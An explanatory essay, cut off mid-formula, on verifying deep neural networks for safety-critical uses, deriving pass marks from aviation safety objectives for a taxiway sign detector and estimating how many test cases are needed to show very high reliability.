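# Verifying the trustworthiness of deep neural networks with benchmarks on safety-critical tasks

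## What does it mean to verify a network with a benchmark?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by weights, adds an offset and passes the sums through a simple non-linear rule, often ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A training procedure adjusts the weights and offsets until the outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Deep learning cut the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 26% to under 3%, according to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

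Engineers want to use deep neural networks for safety-critical tasks such as landing an aircraft, driving a car or reading a scan for tumours, where a wrong output can lead to injury, death or serious damage. Someone must first check that the network is good enough. With ordinary software, a reviewer can read the code against its specification. A network has millions of weights and no line of code that defines a tumour or a runway, so most of the evidence comes from running it on cases with known answers. Machine-learning researchers routinely do this with benchmarks, each of which consists of a fixed set of test cases, a metric that scores the outputs, and a procedure for running and scoring the tests.

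It is hard to settle whether a good benchmark score shows that a network is fit for a safety-critical task, partly because safety engineers and machine-learning researchers use the same words for different things.

### A camera on a taxiway

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from aviation. An aircraft is taxiing towards an area that is closed to aircraft and has a No Entry sign at its edge. A forward-facing camera films the scene, and a network searches each image for the sign. A counting step confirms the sign if the network found it in at least six of twelve successive images, and the system then alerts the pilots. The pilots must still watch for signs themselves, so the alert is an extra layer of protection.

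Pai requires the whole component (the network plus the counting step) to detect a sign with a probability of at least 0.9998, which means missing at most about two signs in 10,000. The network alone needs a detection probability of 0.9 per image, because it has twelve chances to detect each sign.

Both figures concern recall, the share of the signs present that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reported signs that are real. A detector that correctly reported one sign and missed all the others would have perfect precision but be useless on a taxiway.

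It may seem odd to speak of probability at all, since a trained network that has stopped learning gives the same output for the same image every time. The chance lies in which images the aircraft meets. Pai defines the failure probability of a network $f$ as

$$\Pr(f(x)\neq y)=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where $y$ is the correct output for input $x$, $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the network gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr_X(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs in use. Engineers call that last distribution the operational profile. The error rate on a test set is an estimate of this sum. One consequence is easy to miss: the failure probability can change when the aircraft moves to another airport, although every weight in the network stays the same.

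### Trustworthiness as a list of properties

A network can be unfit in more ways than missing signs. The usual word for fitness in all these respects is trustworthiness, which ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), from the international standards bodies, defines as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This definition has almost no content until someone lists the expectations, and the document lists more than a dozen characteristics, from accuracy to usability. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency, lists seven. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, has also proposed detailed specifications for "AI trustworthiness" in response to the EU's AI Act.

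Test sets can measure some of these properties, the simplest being accuracy. Robustness, in the ISO/IEC sense, is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, and a network can be accurate without being robust. For example, the National Academies describe network-controlled racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions beat the drones easily.

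Two further properties concern the uncertainty of the network's outputs. Calibration means that the network's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a calibrated network detects 1,000 signs with 90% confidence each, about 900 should be real. Out-of-distribution detection is the ability to identify inputs unlike those in training, such as images taken through a lens covered in de-icing fluid.

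In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 image networks on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration and three kinds of robustness. They excluded out-of-distribution detection and explainability because a score for either depends on the separate method attached to the network. They warn that each of their test protocols is only a proxy for the quality it targets. Improving one quality can also worsen another. For example, training on adversarial examples (inputs with small, deliberate alterations that cause errors) made networks more robust to such inputs but less accurate on ordinary ones.

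That trade-off is a reason to be wary of a single overall trustworthiness score. Hesse and colleagues propose one with user-adjustable weights for choosing between networks, which seems a reasonable use. But in a safety decision, a good average can hide a failure on one property. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which suggests setting a separate requirement for each property that matters in a given use.

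A test set cannot measure some other properties on the lists, such as accountability and controllability. ISO/IEC defines accountability, for systems, as the ability to trace actions uniquely to whoever or whatever took them. Controllability means that a human or another external agent can intervene. These properties depend on event logs, brake pedals, cockpit procedures and the allocation of responsibility. An inspector can check these, and a trial with pilots can show whether people intervene in time. Labelled images cannot test either property, because even a network with perfect recall could be installed in an aircraft that keeps no record of its alerts.

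### Verification, validation and proof

SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* reproduces the ISO definition of verification used in systems engineering, which is confirmation by objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. The definition of validation is almost the same, but the requirements are those of a specific intended use. In practice, verification compares the product with its written requirements, while validation compares it with what people need.

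A product can pass verification and still fail validation. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, from the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics, presents a case study of a similar sign-reading network. Its written requirements include a precision of at least 95% and a delay of at most 500 milliseconds, under normal lighting and in clear visibility. If a network met all the requirements and an airline then relied on it in heavy rain, the verification would be sound, but the product would still be wrong for the job. A benchmark can support verification directly, but it supports validation only as far as the requirements and test cases match the actual use.

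Verification takes two forms. Testing runs the network on a finite number of inputs and counts the errors. Formal verification proves mathematically that the network satisfies some property for every input in a defined set, for instance that no change below a certain size to one particular image will alter the output. Not all sources use "verification" for both. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) kept the word for methods with provable guarantees and treated testing as a less demanding complement that could handle large networks. NASA's systems engineers say product verification "proves" conformity to requirements, but they do not mean a mathematical proof. A reader who moves between the two communities should check which meaning is intended.

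### Three uses of one word

Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that "benchmark" can refer to a set of tasks, a scoring rule, a public comparison and sometimes a threshold for a decision. In work on safety-critical networks, benchmarks are mainly used to rank networks, to test one network against a requirement, and to compare the software tools that prove properties of networks.

Most benchmarks are meant to rank networks. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) include a public leaderboard in their definition of a benchmark, along with tasks, datasets and metrics. There is decent evidence that rankings of image networks carry over to new data. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, as Koyejo recounts, but the order of the networks hardly changed. In *The emerging science of machine learning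 benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt concludes that benchmarks contribute to science more through rankings than through scores.

Hardt adds that rankings are less stable for language models, where adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order of the top models. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reanalysed a leaderboard for software-engineering tasks and put 13 models in its leading tier, because the data could not rule out sixth place for any of them.

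Testing a network against a requirement is different from ranking it against other networks. Suppose one sign detector confirms 97% of the signs it passes and another confirms 96%. A large enough test set would clearly rank the first above the second, and a researcher could publish that result. But Pai's requirement is 99.98%, which allows two misses in 10,000 encounters with a sign. The better detector would miss 300 and the worse one 400, which are 150 and 200 times the allowed number. Since both fail, the difference between them doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to install one.

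By the same arithmetic, some impressive scores are too low for a safety-critical task. On MNIST, a classic set of handwritten digits, the best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider it "solved", as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* notes. They mean that it no longer separates good methods from better ones. An accuracy of 99.87% still leaves 13 errors in 10,000, more than six times as many as would be acceptable on a taxiway.

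It also matters what the percentage counts. If 97% and 96% were recall per image, both detectors would clear the mark of 0.9 that Pai sets for the network alone. The 2019 ImageNet result is reassuring about rankings but bad news for verification, because a requirement concerns the level of performance, and that level dropped by 11 points or more on new pictures of the same kinds of things. Koyejo calls a benchmark used to rank networks a compass and one used to verify a requirement a certificate. Success as a compass does not show that a benchmark can serve as a certificate.

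The comparison of proof tools evaluates programs rather than networks. Each test case consists of a network and a property, and the program tries to prove the property or find a counterexample. The National Academies describe competitions of this sort, which compare tools on the size of network they can handle, the soundness of their answers and their speed. A win shows that a tool is good at proving properties, but it is no evidence about the sign detector until somebody runs the tool on that detector with a property that matters for taxiing.

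### What a safety dataset should contain

Researchers have many datasets for ranking networks but few for checking them against requirements. The National Academies found that few public datasets exist for safety-critical systems, and that those cover very few applications. They call for many more, for different applications and for five types of component: networks trained on labelled examples, detectors of novel inputs, detectors of when a system has left the conditions it was designed for, controllers trained by trial and error, and models of the human user.

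Under their specification, such a dataset should divide the task into scenarios, quantify the severity of the harm that could result in each, and include a range of probability distributions over the scenarios. The goal is to keep risk, which is harm multiplied by probability, below a chosen tolerance for every distribution in the range. An ordinary benchmark, by contrast, reports an average over one fixed mix of cases.

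Invented numbers for the sign detector show why the range matters. Suppose the detector misses one sign in 10,000 in ordinary light and one in 100 when low sun shines into the camera, and every miss is equally harmful. At an airport where 1% of encounters happen in low sun, the failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199, just under Pai's limit of 0.0002. At an airport where the share is 10%, it is 0.00109, more than five times the limit. A benchmark with the first airport's mix of lighting would have passed the detector even though it exceeds the limit at the second airport.

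A drawback of the proposal is that someone must choose the scenarios, the harm figures and the range of distributions. These choices are judgements about the world and about values, which a dataset can only record. NIST likewise leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

### The parts of a verification claim

A claim that a network has passed a safety test has five parts. Pai's figures for the network alone fill them in as follows.

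| Part | What it fixes | For the sign-detecting network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The property, and the thing that must have it | The network finds a No Entry sign in an image that contains one |
| Metric | The quantity to compute | Recall per image |
| Pass mark | The value the metric must reach | At least 0.9 |
| Test set | The cases, and the conditions they stand for | Independent images from a distribution representative of actual use |
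| Confidence | How far chance may have distorted the score | At most one chance in 1,000 that the measured error rate is off by more than 0.012 |

Published results often report a metric but omit details needed to interpret it, such as the number of test images and the conditions in which they were taken. A network with a true recall of only 0.7 has about a 15% chance of getting nine or more right out of ten images, so a reported recall of 0.9 from such a small test is weak evidence. Similarly, a recall of 0.9 on images from sunny mornings supports a claim only about performance on sunny mornings.

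The requirement also has to name the thing under test. The National Academies distinguish evaluating a trained model from evaluating the whole system in the setting where people will use it, and they found methods for the second much less developed. In the taxiway example, the two evaluations differ even within a single component. A test can show that the network finds the sign in nine images out of ten. Concluding that the component finds 9,998 signs out of 10,000 requires assuming that misses in successive images are independent, which would be false if a truck were parked in front of the sign.

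## How does a safety requirement become a pass mark?

Pai's two figures for the taxiway, 0.9998 for the whole component and 0.9 for the network inside it, come from a calculation that starts with the harm a missed sign could do. Aviation engineers grade each possible failure by its worst credible effect, and the grade sets the maximum probability allowed for that failure. They then divide that probability among the parts of the system. Some algebra converts the network's share into a required score on a test set.

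### Severity sets the limit

FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance for large aircraft, ties severity to probability as follows.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
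| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Engineers call such a limit a quantitative safety objective. The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to happen less than once in 10 million flight hours. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share of the total.

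The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed to them, and to other fail-safe rules, have been acceptably safe in service. That is a decent reason, but the evidence comes from conventional equipment, not neural networks. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The severity of a failure depends on how the aircraft uses the network's output, so very different limits can apply to the same network. The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics considers its sign reader in three roles. If the system only announces signs to a pilot, its failures are minor. If it can also make an emergency stop, which the pilot can override, they are major. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, they are hazardous or catastrophic. In the FAA's table, the limit for catastrophic failures is a million times stricter than the limit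 for minor ones.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, give a notional table of hazards for an aircraft that uses a camera to land. They grade a failure to detect the runway as major and allow it once in 10,000 approaches. If one approach counts as one flight hour, that is ten times the rate the FAA allows for a major failure. A looser limit at this first step makes the pass mark looser too.

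Pai grades a malfunction of the No Entry alert as minor because the pilots are still looking out for signs themselves, so the objective is a probability below one in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai's derivation demonstrates a method, but for large aircraft the FAA gives that number only for reference and does not require a calculation to show that a minor failure stays below it.

### Dividing the limit among components

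Engineers draw a fault tree to divide an objective among components. They start from the unwanted event, write down everything that could directly cause it, then everything that could cause each of those, and stop at parts whose failure rates they can estimate or limit. The probabilities roughly add when any one cause is enough, and multiply when several independent causes must coincide. For example, if two independent parts each fail once in 1,000 hours, the event happens about twice in 1,000 hours if either failure can cause it, but about once in a million hours if both parts must fail in the same hour.

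Aviation engineers conventionally leave software out of this arithmetic because a coding error, unlike a worn bearing, is not a random event. Instead, they control software through the rigour of its development, using a stricter process when the possible failure is more severe. This works poorly for a network, which will make some errors however carefully engineers develop it. The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that the design of the system must allow for its errors.

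It was unclear whether fault trees could accommodate a learned component. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) listed it as an open question whether probabilistic safety assessment could be adapted to machine learning, and *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) reported no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components. Engineers are still working on the problem. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues assess an AI-assisted runway-alignment system at several levels, looking for failure conditions that arise from machine learning itself.

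Pai treats the network in the fault tree as a part that fails at random. The justification is that, under the earlier definition of failure probability, even a deterministic network has an error rate. Recommended practice allows only hardware failures at the bottom of a fault tree. Pai replies that the arithmetic works for any event with a probability. That seems right, but the network's failure probability then holds only for one operational profile.

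The system and its failure budgets come from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). Pai's revised tree has a malfunction of the alert at the top. Below it are faults in the flight warning system, random hardware failures, and a malfunction of the braking controller, which can result from wrong output from the sign-detecting component. Pai also corrects a mistake in the earlier tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing while all the equipment works normally, as happens when a network fails to detect a sign.

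The limit for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 per flight. The average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai halves the limit to 2 in 10,000. Pai states the new limit per taxi operation, although halving it suggests that it applies to each sign.

The objective is set per hour, but the calculation applies it per flight because the FAA does not let engineers use hours of cruising to average down a risk that exists only during taxiing. They must count each flight as one hour. On that reading, missed signs use up 40% of the one in 1,000 that the objective allows, leaving 60% for everything else that could make the alert fail. This split is a design choice. A team with a less reliable warning system would have to give the network a smaller share, which would raise the network's pass mark.

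### From 2 in 10,000 to nine images in ten

The component gets 12 images of each sign because of the distance an aircraft needs to stop. At a taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.43 metres per second, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. Detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign. That leaves about 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in 1.2 seconds, so the camera must take about ten images a second to supply all 12.

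Let $p$ be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. Since the component needs 6 detections in 12 images, it fails after 7 or more misses. If each image is an independent trial with the same $p$, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}\,p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The coefficient $\binom{12}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose which $i$ of the 12 images are misses. Setting the sum equal to 0.0002 gives a $p$ of about 0.124, the highest miss rate that meets the objective. Pai sets the pass mark at 0.1, which is a recall of 0.9 per image, to leave a margin for error in the test. The tolerance of 0.012 on the measured error rate is half that margin.

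A network that misses one sign image in ten can satisfy a requirement of 99.98% because it is very unlikely to miss seven or more images out of 12, when the expected number is 1.2. The probability that seven particular images all fail is $0.1^7$, or one in 10 million. There are 792 ways to choose the seven, so the probability of at least seven misses is no more than 792 times that, which is less than one in 10,000. The exact probability is 0.00005, a quarter of the 0.0002 that the requirement allows.

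The pass mark also depends on how many detections the component needs. If it needed only 5, the same formula would permit a miss rate of about 0.17, and if it needed 7, about 0.08. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 0.19, using a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events. Pai considers their justification weak. By the binomial formula, their combination fails 4 times in 10,000, twice the effective allowance. A network with a miss rate of 0.18 would pass under their calculation and fail under the binomial one, although both use the same safety objective.

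### When misses come together

All of this assumes that a miss in one image doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The four invented detectors in the table below each have a recall of 0.9 per image, so they would get the same score on a test of single images.

| How the misses fall | Probability of failing to confirm a sign | Relative to the allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 0.00005 | A quarter |
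| Independently, except that in 0.15% of encounters all 12 images succeed or fail together | 0.0002 | Equal |
| Low sun in 1% of encounters raises the miss rate to 90%; otherwise it is about 9% | 0.01 | 50 times |
| All 12 images always succeed or fail together | 0.1 | 500 times |

The last row is extreme, but the second and third are plausible. The 12 images span little more than a second, and the effect of low sun, a dirty lens or a parked truck usually lasts longer than that. Just three such encounters in 2,000 use up the whole margin.

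The second joint study of neural networks in aviation by EASA and the company Daedalean distinguishes two kinds of error on successive frames. Some errors are isolated, and changing a single pixel might correct the output. Because the next frame is slightly different, the network is no more likely than usual to get it wrong. Other errors affect several frames in a row, because the network had little training data for those conditions or because the task is inherently harder in them. The study therefore recommends measuring average error separately on subsets of the operating conditions. For the sign detector, that would mean a separate recall figure for low sun.

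Pai concedes that successive images are correlated, as are the network's responses to them, but defends the assumption because it is only used to set the requirements. Whoever verifies the component must use real, correlated image sequences and check every requirement, including the limit of 2 in 10,000 for the component as a whole. Pai also says the requirements meet the safety objective by construction, and calls them the tolerable worst case.

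Testing whole sequences would solve the problem. A component that fails in at most 2 in 10,000 real encounters is good enough, however its misses are distributed. But that test, rather than the 0.9 mark, would then establish safety, and it takes far more data than testing for a one-in-ten miss rate. The claim about construction is weaker, because the algebra guarantees the result only if misses are independent. A network that fails throughout an encounter does more damage than one with random misses and the same recall. The 0.9 mark is probably best used for screening. A network well below it is not worth testing further, but one above it still needs a test on whole encounters.

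The FAA requires engineers to treat a set of failures as a single failure unless they can show that the failures are independent, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe. The binomial formula shows why this rule is necessary. Suppose the sign detector had to replace the pilot and its allowance shrank by a factor of a million, to 2 in 10 billion. The formula would then require a recall of about 98.4% per image, up from 87.6%. It is hard to believe that such a small improvement would make the detector safe without a pilot. The formula gives this result only because it multiplies the chances of seven misses as if they were independent.

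Railway engineers face the same problem with a tighter limit. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, study driverless freight trains, where the detector may miss an obstacle at most once in 10 million hours. They conclude from published performance data that a single network cannot achieve this. Their design pairs a network with a conventional image-processing program and treats the track as blocked if either reports an obstacle. A further voting step combines the results of three such pairs. They calculate that the full design can meet the limit on trains travelling at up to 120 kilometres per hour.

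That result also depends on independence, this time between channels instead of successive images. Gleirscher and colleagues require a statistical test to show that the two channels in a pair fail independently. Using a different method in each channel should help, because two networks trained on similar pictures may well share blind spots. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, 2023) relies on two dissimilar networks to qualify a sign reader for a role in which failures are major. Checking whether the networks are dissimilar enough requires measuring how often they fail together. Two networks that each miss 10% of signs will miss the same sign 1% of the time if they fail independently, and up to 10% of the time if they don't.

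### False alarms

Pai's calculation covers only scenes that contain a No Entry sign. The fault tree allots 2 in 10,000 to any malfunction of sign detection, including confirming a sign that is not there, but Pai assigns all of it to missed signs. The paper also assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic, and plans to account for false alarms with a model that has more than two outcomes per image.

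Requiring fewer detections for an alert reduces missed signs but increases false alarms. Suppose the network wrongly reports a sign in 10% of images without one, again independently. The probability of at least 6 false detections in 12 images is about 0.0005, and the probability of at least 5 is about 0.004. Lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 therefore makes false alerts about eight times as common.

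False alerts also have more chances to occur than missed signs, because an aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight but taxies for minutes with none in view. Five minutes contain 250 separate windows of 1.2 seconds, so even the rule of 6 in 12 would produce a false alert on about one taxi in eight. A network with 90% recall could meet the requirement for missed signs and still give so many false alerts that pilots switch it off. To prevent this, the requirements would also have to limit false detections per image, and that limit would have to be much lower than the limit on misses.

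### Pass marks for other properties

Recall is the only property for which Pai derives a justified number from a safety objective. Another figure on Pai's list, the limit on the share of misses in a sequence of 12 images, is partly a convention. The limit is 0.187, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation, but nothing in the safety objective justifies adding one standard deviation instead of two. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would exceed the limit in about 11% of sequences, even if its misses were independent.

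Published derivations for other properties are scarce. Pai reviewed earlier work and found papers that set performance and robustness targets for pedestrian detectors, but with little explanation of how the values followed from a safety objective. Other researchers estimate how reliable a trained network is, which is useful for checking a requirement but not for deciding what the requirement should be.

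For robustness, Pai offers a proposal without numbers. The permitted error of 0.124 would have two parts, one for failures on disturbed or abnormal images and one for failures on ordinary images that the network has not seen before:

$$R = R^{(r)} + R^{(g)}$$

This scheme usefully weights each disturbance by how often it occurs, so a network that does badly in freezing fog could still pass at an airport that hardly ever has any. It is less suited to adversarial examples, whose frequency depends on how many people try to attack the system. Pai also cites an approach based on human eyesight, in which a network must cope with any change to an image that leaves human performance unaffected. Human performance gives a reason for choosing that threshold, but people might themselves miss more than 2 signs in 10,000.

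There seems to be no published derivation of a maximum calibration error from a hazard. Such a derivation would have to start from a decision that uses the network's confidence. Suppose a system acts on an output only when the stated confidence is 99%, and the fault tree allows 1% of those outputs to be wrong. If only 98% of them are right, the system makes twice as many errors as allowed. The safety objective therefore limits overconfidence at the threshold for acting. Researchers often report calibration error as an average over all confidence levels. That average can be small even when the error at the threshold is too large, so a pass mark for it is only a convention.

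Out-of-distribution detection is easier to fit into a fault tree, because the detector protects the system against a specific event. EASA and Daedalean treat the detector as a safety monitor that needs much the same statistical analysis as the network itself. They give no fixed reliability figure for it, because the required reliability depends on the safety argument for the whole system.

Setting a pass mark for the detector requires knowing how often the network will meet unfamiliar inputs, as a rough calculation for the taxiway shows. Suppose half of the allowance, or one in 10,000, goes to unfamiliar inputs, and the network always misses the sign in them. If they turn up in one encounter in 1,000, the detector can overlook 10% of them and still meet the target. But somebody has to justify the figure of one in 1,000. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for some conditions, such as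 one in 100 per flight hour for icing from unusually large droplets. Where it has no accepted data, engineers must either justify their own figure or assume that the condition is always present. On that assumption, the detector could overlook only one unfamiliar input in 10,000, which is 1,000 times stricter. Nobody has a table of how often a taxiing camera will meet something unlike its training images, so a round target such as 95% detection is also a convention.

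## How many test cases does it take to show that a requirement is met?

Pai's requirement allows the sign-detecting component to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000. Suppose a test aircraft taxis past 1,000 signs and the component confirms them all. A component that misses one sign in 1,000 on average, five times the limit, would get a perfect score about 37% of the time. A perfect score on 1,000 signs is therefore weak evidence that the component meets the requirement.

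### The failure-free bound

If a component fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent tests, it passes them all with probability $(1-p)^n$. Engineers who want to show that the failure probability is below $p$ choose an $n$ that makes this chance small, usually 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The last step works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. For a limit of 0.0002, the component must confirm about 15,000 signs without a miss. At two signs per flight, that takes about 7,500 flights, which is expensive but possible.

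Engineers can also plan to allow one miss. The chance of at most one miss is $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1}$, which falls to 5% at about 23,700 encounters. They have to choose the plan before testing begins, because if they aim for 15,000 encounters and extend the test only after a miss, a bad component gets two chances to pass.

The result has "95% confidence" because a component over the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% is easy to mistake for the chance that a component that passed is within the limit. If a manufacturer submitted 20 components that were all just over the limit, about one would pass.

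The bound also depends on what counts as a test. The 15,000 encounters yield 180,000 images but count as only 15,000 tests, because images of the same sign tend to succeed or fail together. All the tests must also use the same version of the software, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, so the count restarts from zero after retraining.

The limit on catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, so the same formula gives 3 billion hours without a failure. A single machine would take about 340,000 years to run that long.

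### Good components that fail the test

A component that meets the requirement can also fail a strict test. If misses are independent, a component whose network just reaches Pai's threshold of 0.9 per image misses one sign in 20,000. That is a quarter of the allowed rate, but the component still has less than a 50% chance of completing 15,000 encounters without a miss.

The power of the test is the probability that a good component passes. Passing any plan in the table gives 95% confidence that a component meets the limit of 2 in 10,000.

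| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing if the component misses 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if it misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% | 31% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% | 46% |
| 12 | 97,200 | Over 99% | 82% |

A developer who wants at least an 80% chance of passing therefore needs about 39,000 encounters for the better component and 97,000 for the other. The failure-free plan suits a developer who expects the component to be far better than the requirement. For a component closer to the limit, 15,000 encounters is a misleadingly low estimate of the testing needed.

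### Measuring a miss rate

The network alone has a looser pass mark, a miss rate of 0.1 per image. It will certainly miss some images, so engineers have to measure the rate. Pai calculates the number of images with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its true value. To keep the error within a tolerance $\epsilon$, except with probability $\delta$, the number of images must be at least

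$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

With a tolerance of 0.012 and a $\delta$ of 0.001, this gives 26,393 images. A measured miss rate of 0.1 would mean a true rate of at most 0.112, below the 0.124 that the safety objective allows.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, so it has to cover the worst case, a rate of 0.5, where results vary the most. The variance of a single hit-or-miss result is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a miss rate of 0.5 but only 0.09 at 0.1. Pai mentions that a normal approximation to the binomial distribution could give a smaller sample. It uses the variance at the expected miss rate:

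$$n \approx \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{\epsilon^2} = \frac{3.29^2 \times 0.09}{0.012^2} \approx 6{,}800$$

Here $z$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds, in either direction, with probability 0.001. The saving depends on the network being about as good as its developers think. At a true miss rate of 0.124, the figure is about 8,200.

Both methods require independent images. If each encounter supplies only one, Pai's method needs 26,393 encounters, while the failure-free test of the whole component would need about 34,500 at the same one-in-1,000 chance of error. The figure of 15,000 for the failure-free test is lower because it allows a one-in-20 chance of error.

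Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare failures because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the error tolerance, and rare failures need a very small tolerance. Measuring the component's failure probability to within 0.0001 would take 380 million encounters.

### The argument that testing cannot show very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with conventional programs. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

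They also examined three possible shortcuts. One is to record how quickly a program improves as engineers fix its faults, and extrapolate. Extrapolation suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults from one experimental program, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Another option is to test faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day: if each test takes a tenth of a second, the full set takes about 16 months. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests have little room to run faster than real time. Computing time is a smaller obstacle for an image network, which can process stored images quickly on many computers, but someone still has to collect the independent encounters.

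The third shortcut is to combine several versions of a program and multiply their failure probabilities. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they are not, the true figure could be once in 10 million hours, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference. This is a serious problem for the railway design of Gleirscher and colleagues, which relies on independent channels to reach a similarly low failure rate. A statistical test can detect strong dependence between two channels but cannot rule out the slight dependence that would matter at such rates.

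Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, the probability that a system survives a further time $t$, after running for $t_0$ without failure, is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

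An observer who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run another 1,000 without one, so giving even odds on a billion hours would first require observing a billion hours without a failure.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock applied the failure-free bound to road traffic in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

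That is the optimistic case, since it requires a perfect record. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of showing that they are safer. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles, or more than 500 years for the same fleet.

The required test mileage is impossibly large only when the failures are rare. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million failure-free miles would be enough to show that self-driving cars have a reported injury rate no higher than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million would be enough for reported crashes. These figures are for test driving before release, and crash records from cars in service are a separate source of evidence.

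I find no mistake in this arithmetic, and the replies to it do not depend on finding one.

Strigini accepted the RAND conclusion in a message that Jones (2025) reproduces in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, but only if miles without an accident are the sole evidence. The replies rely on other evidence or on a cleverer choice of tests.

### Adding prior confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before its final test. Bayesian inference can use that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when testing produces few or no failures, the invented details can determine the answer.

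*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is at or below an ambitious goal $g$. The method then uses the prior distribution that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit this belief.

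When the tests produce no failures, the worst case is easy to work out. The assessor's confidence $\theta$ sits exactly at the goal $g$, and the remaining $1-\theta$ sits just above the required limit $p$, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After $n$ passes, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-g)^n}{\theta(1-g)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

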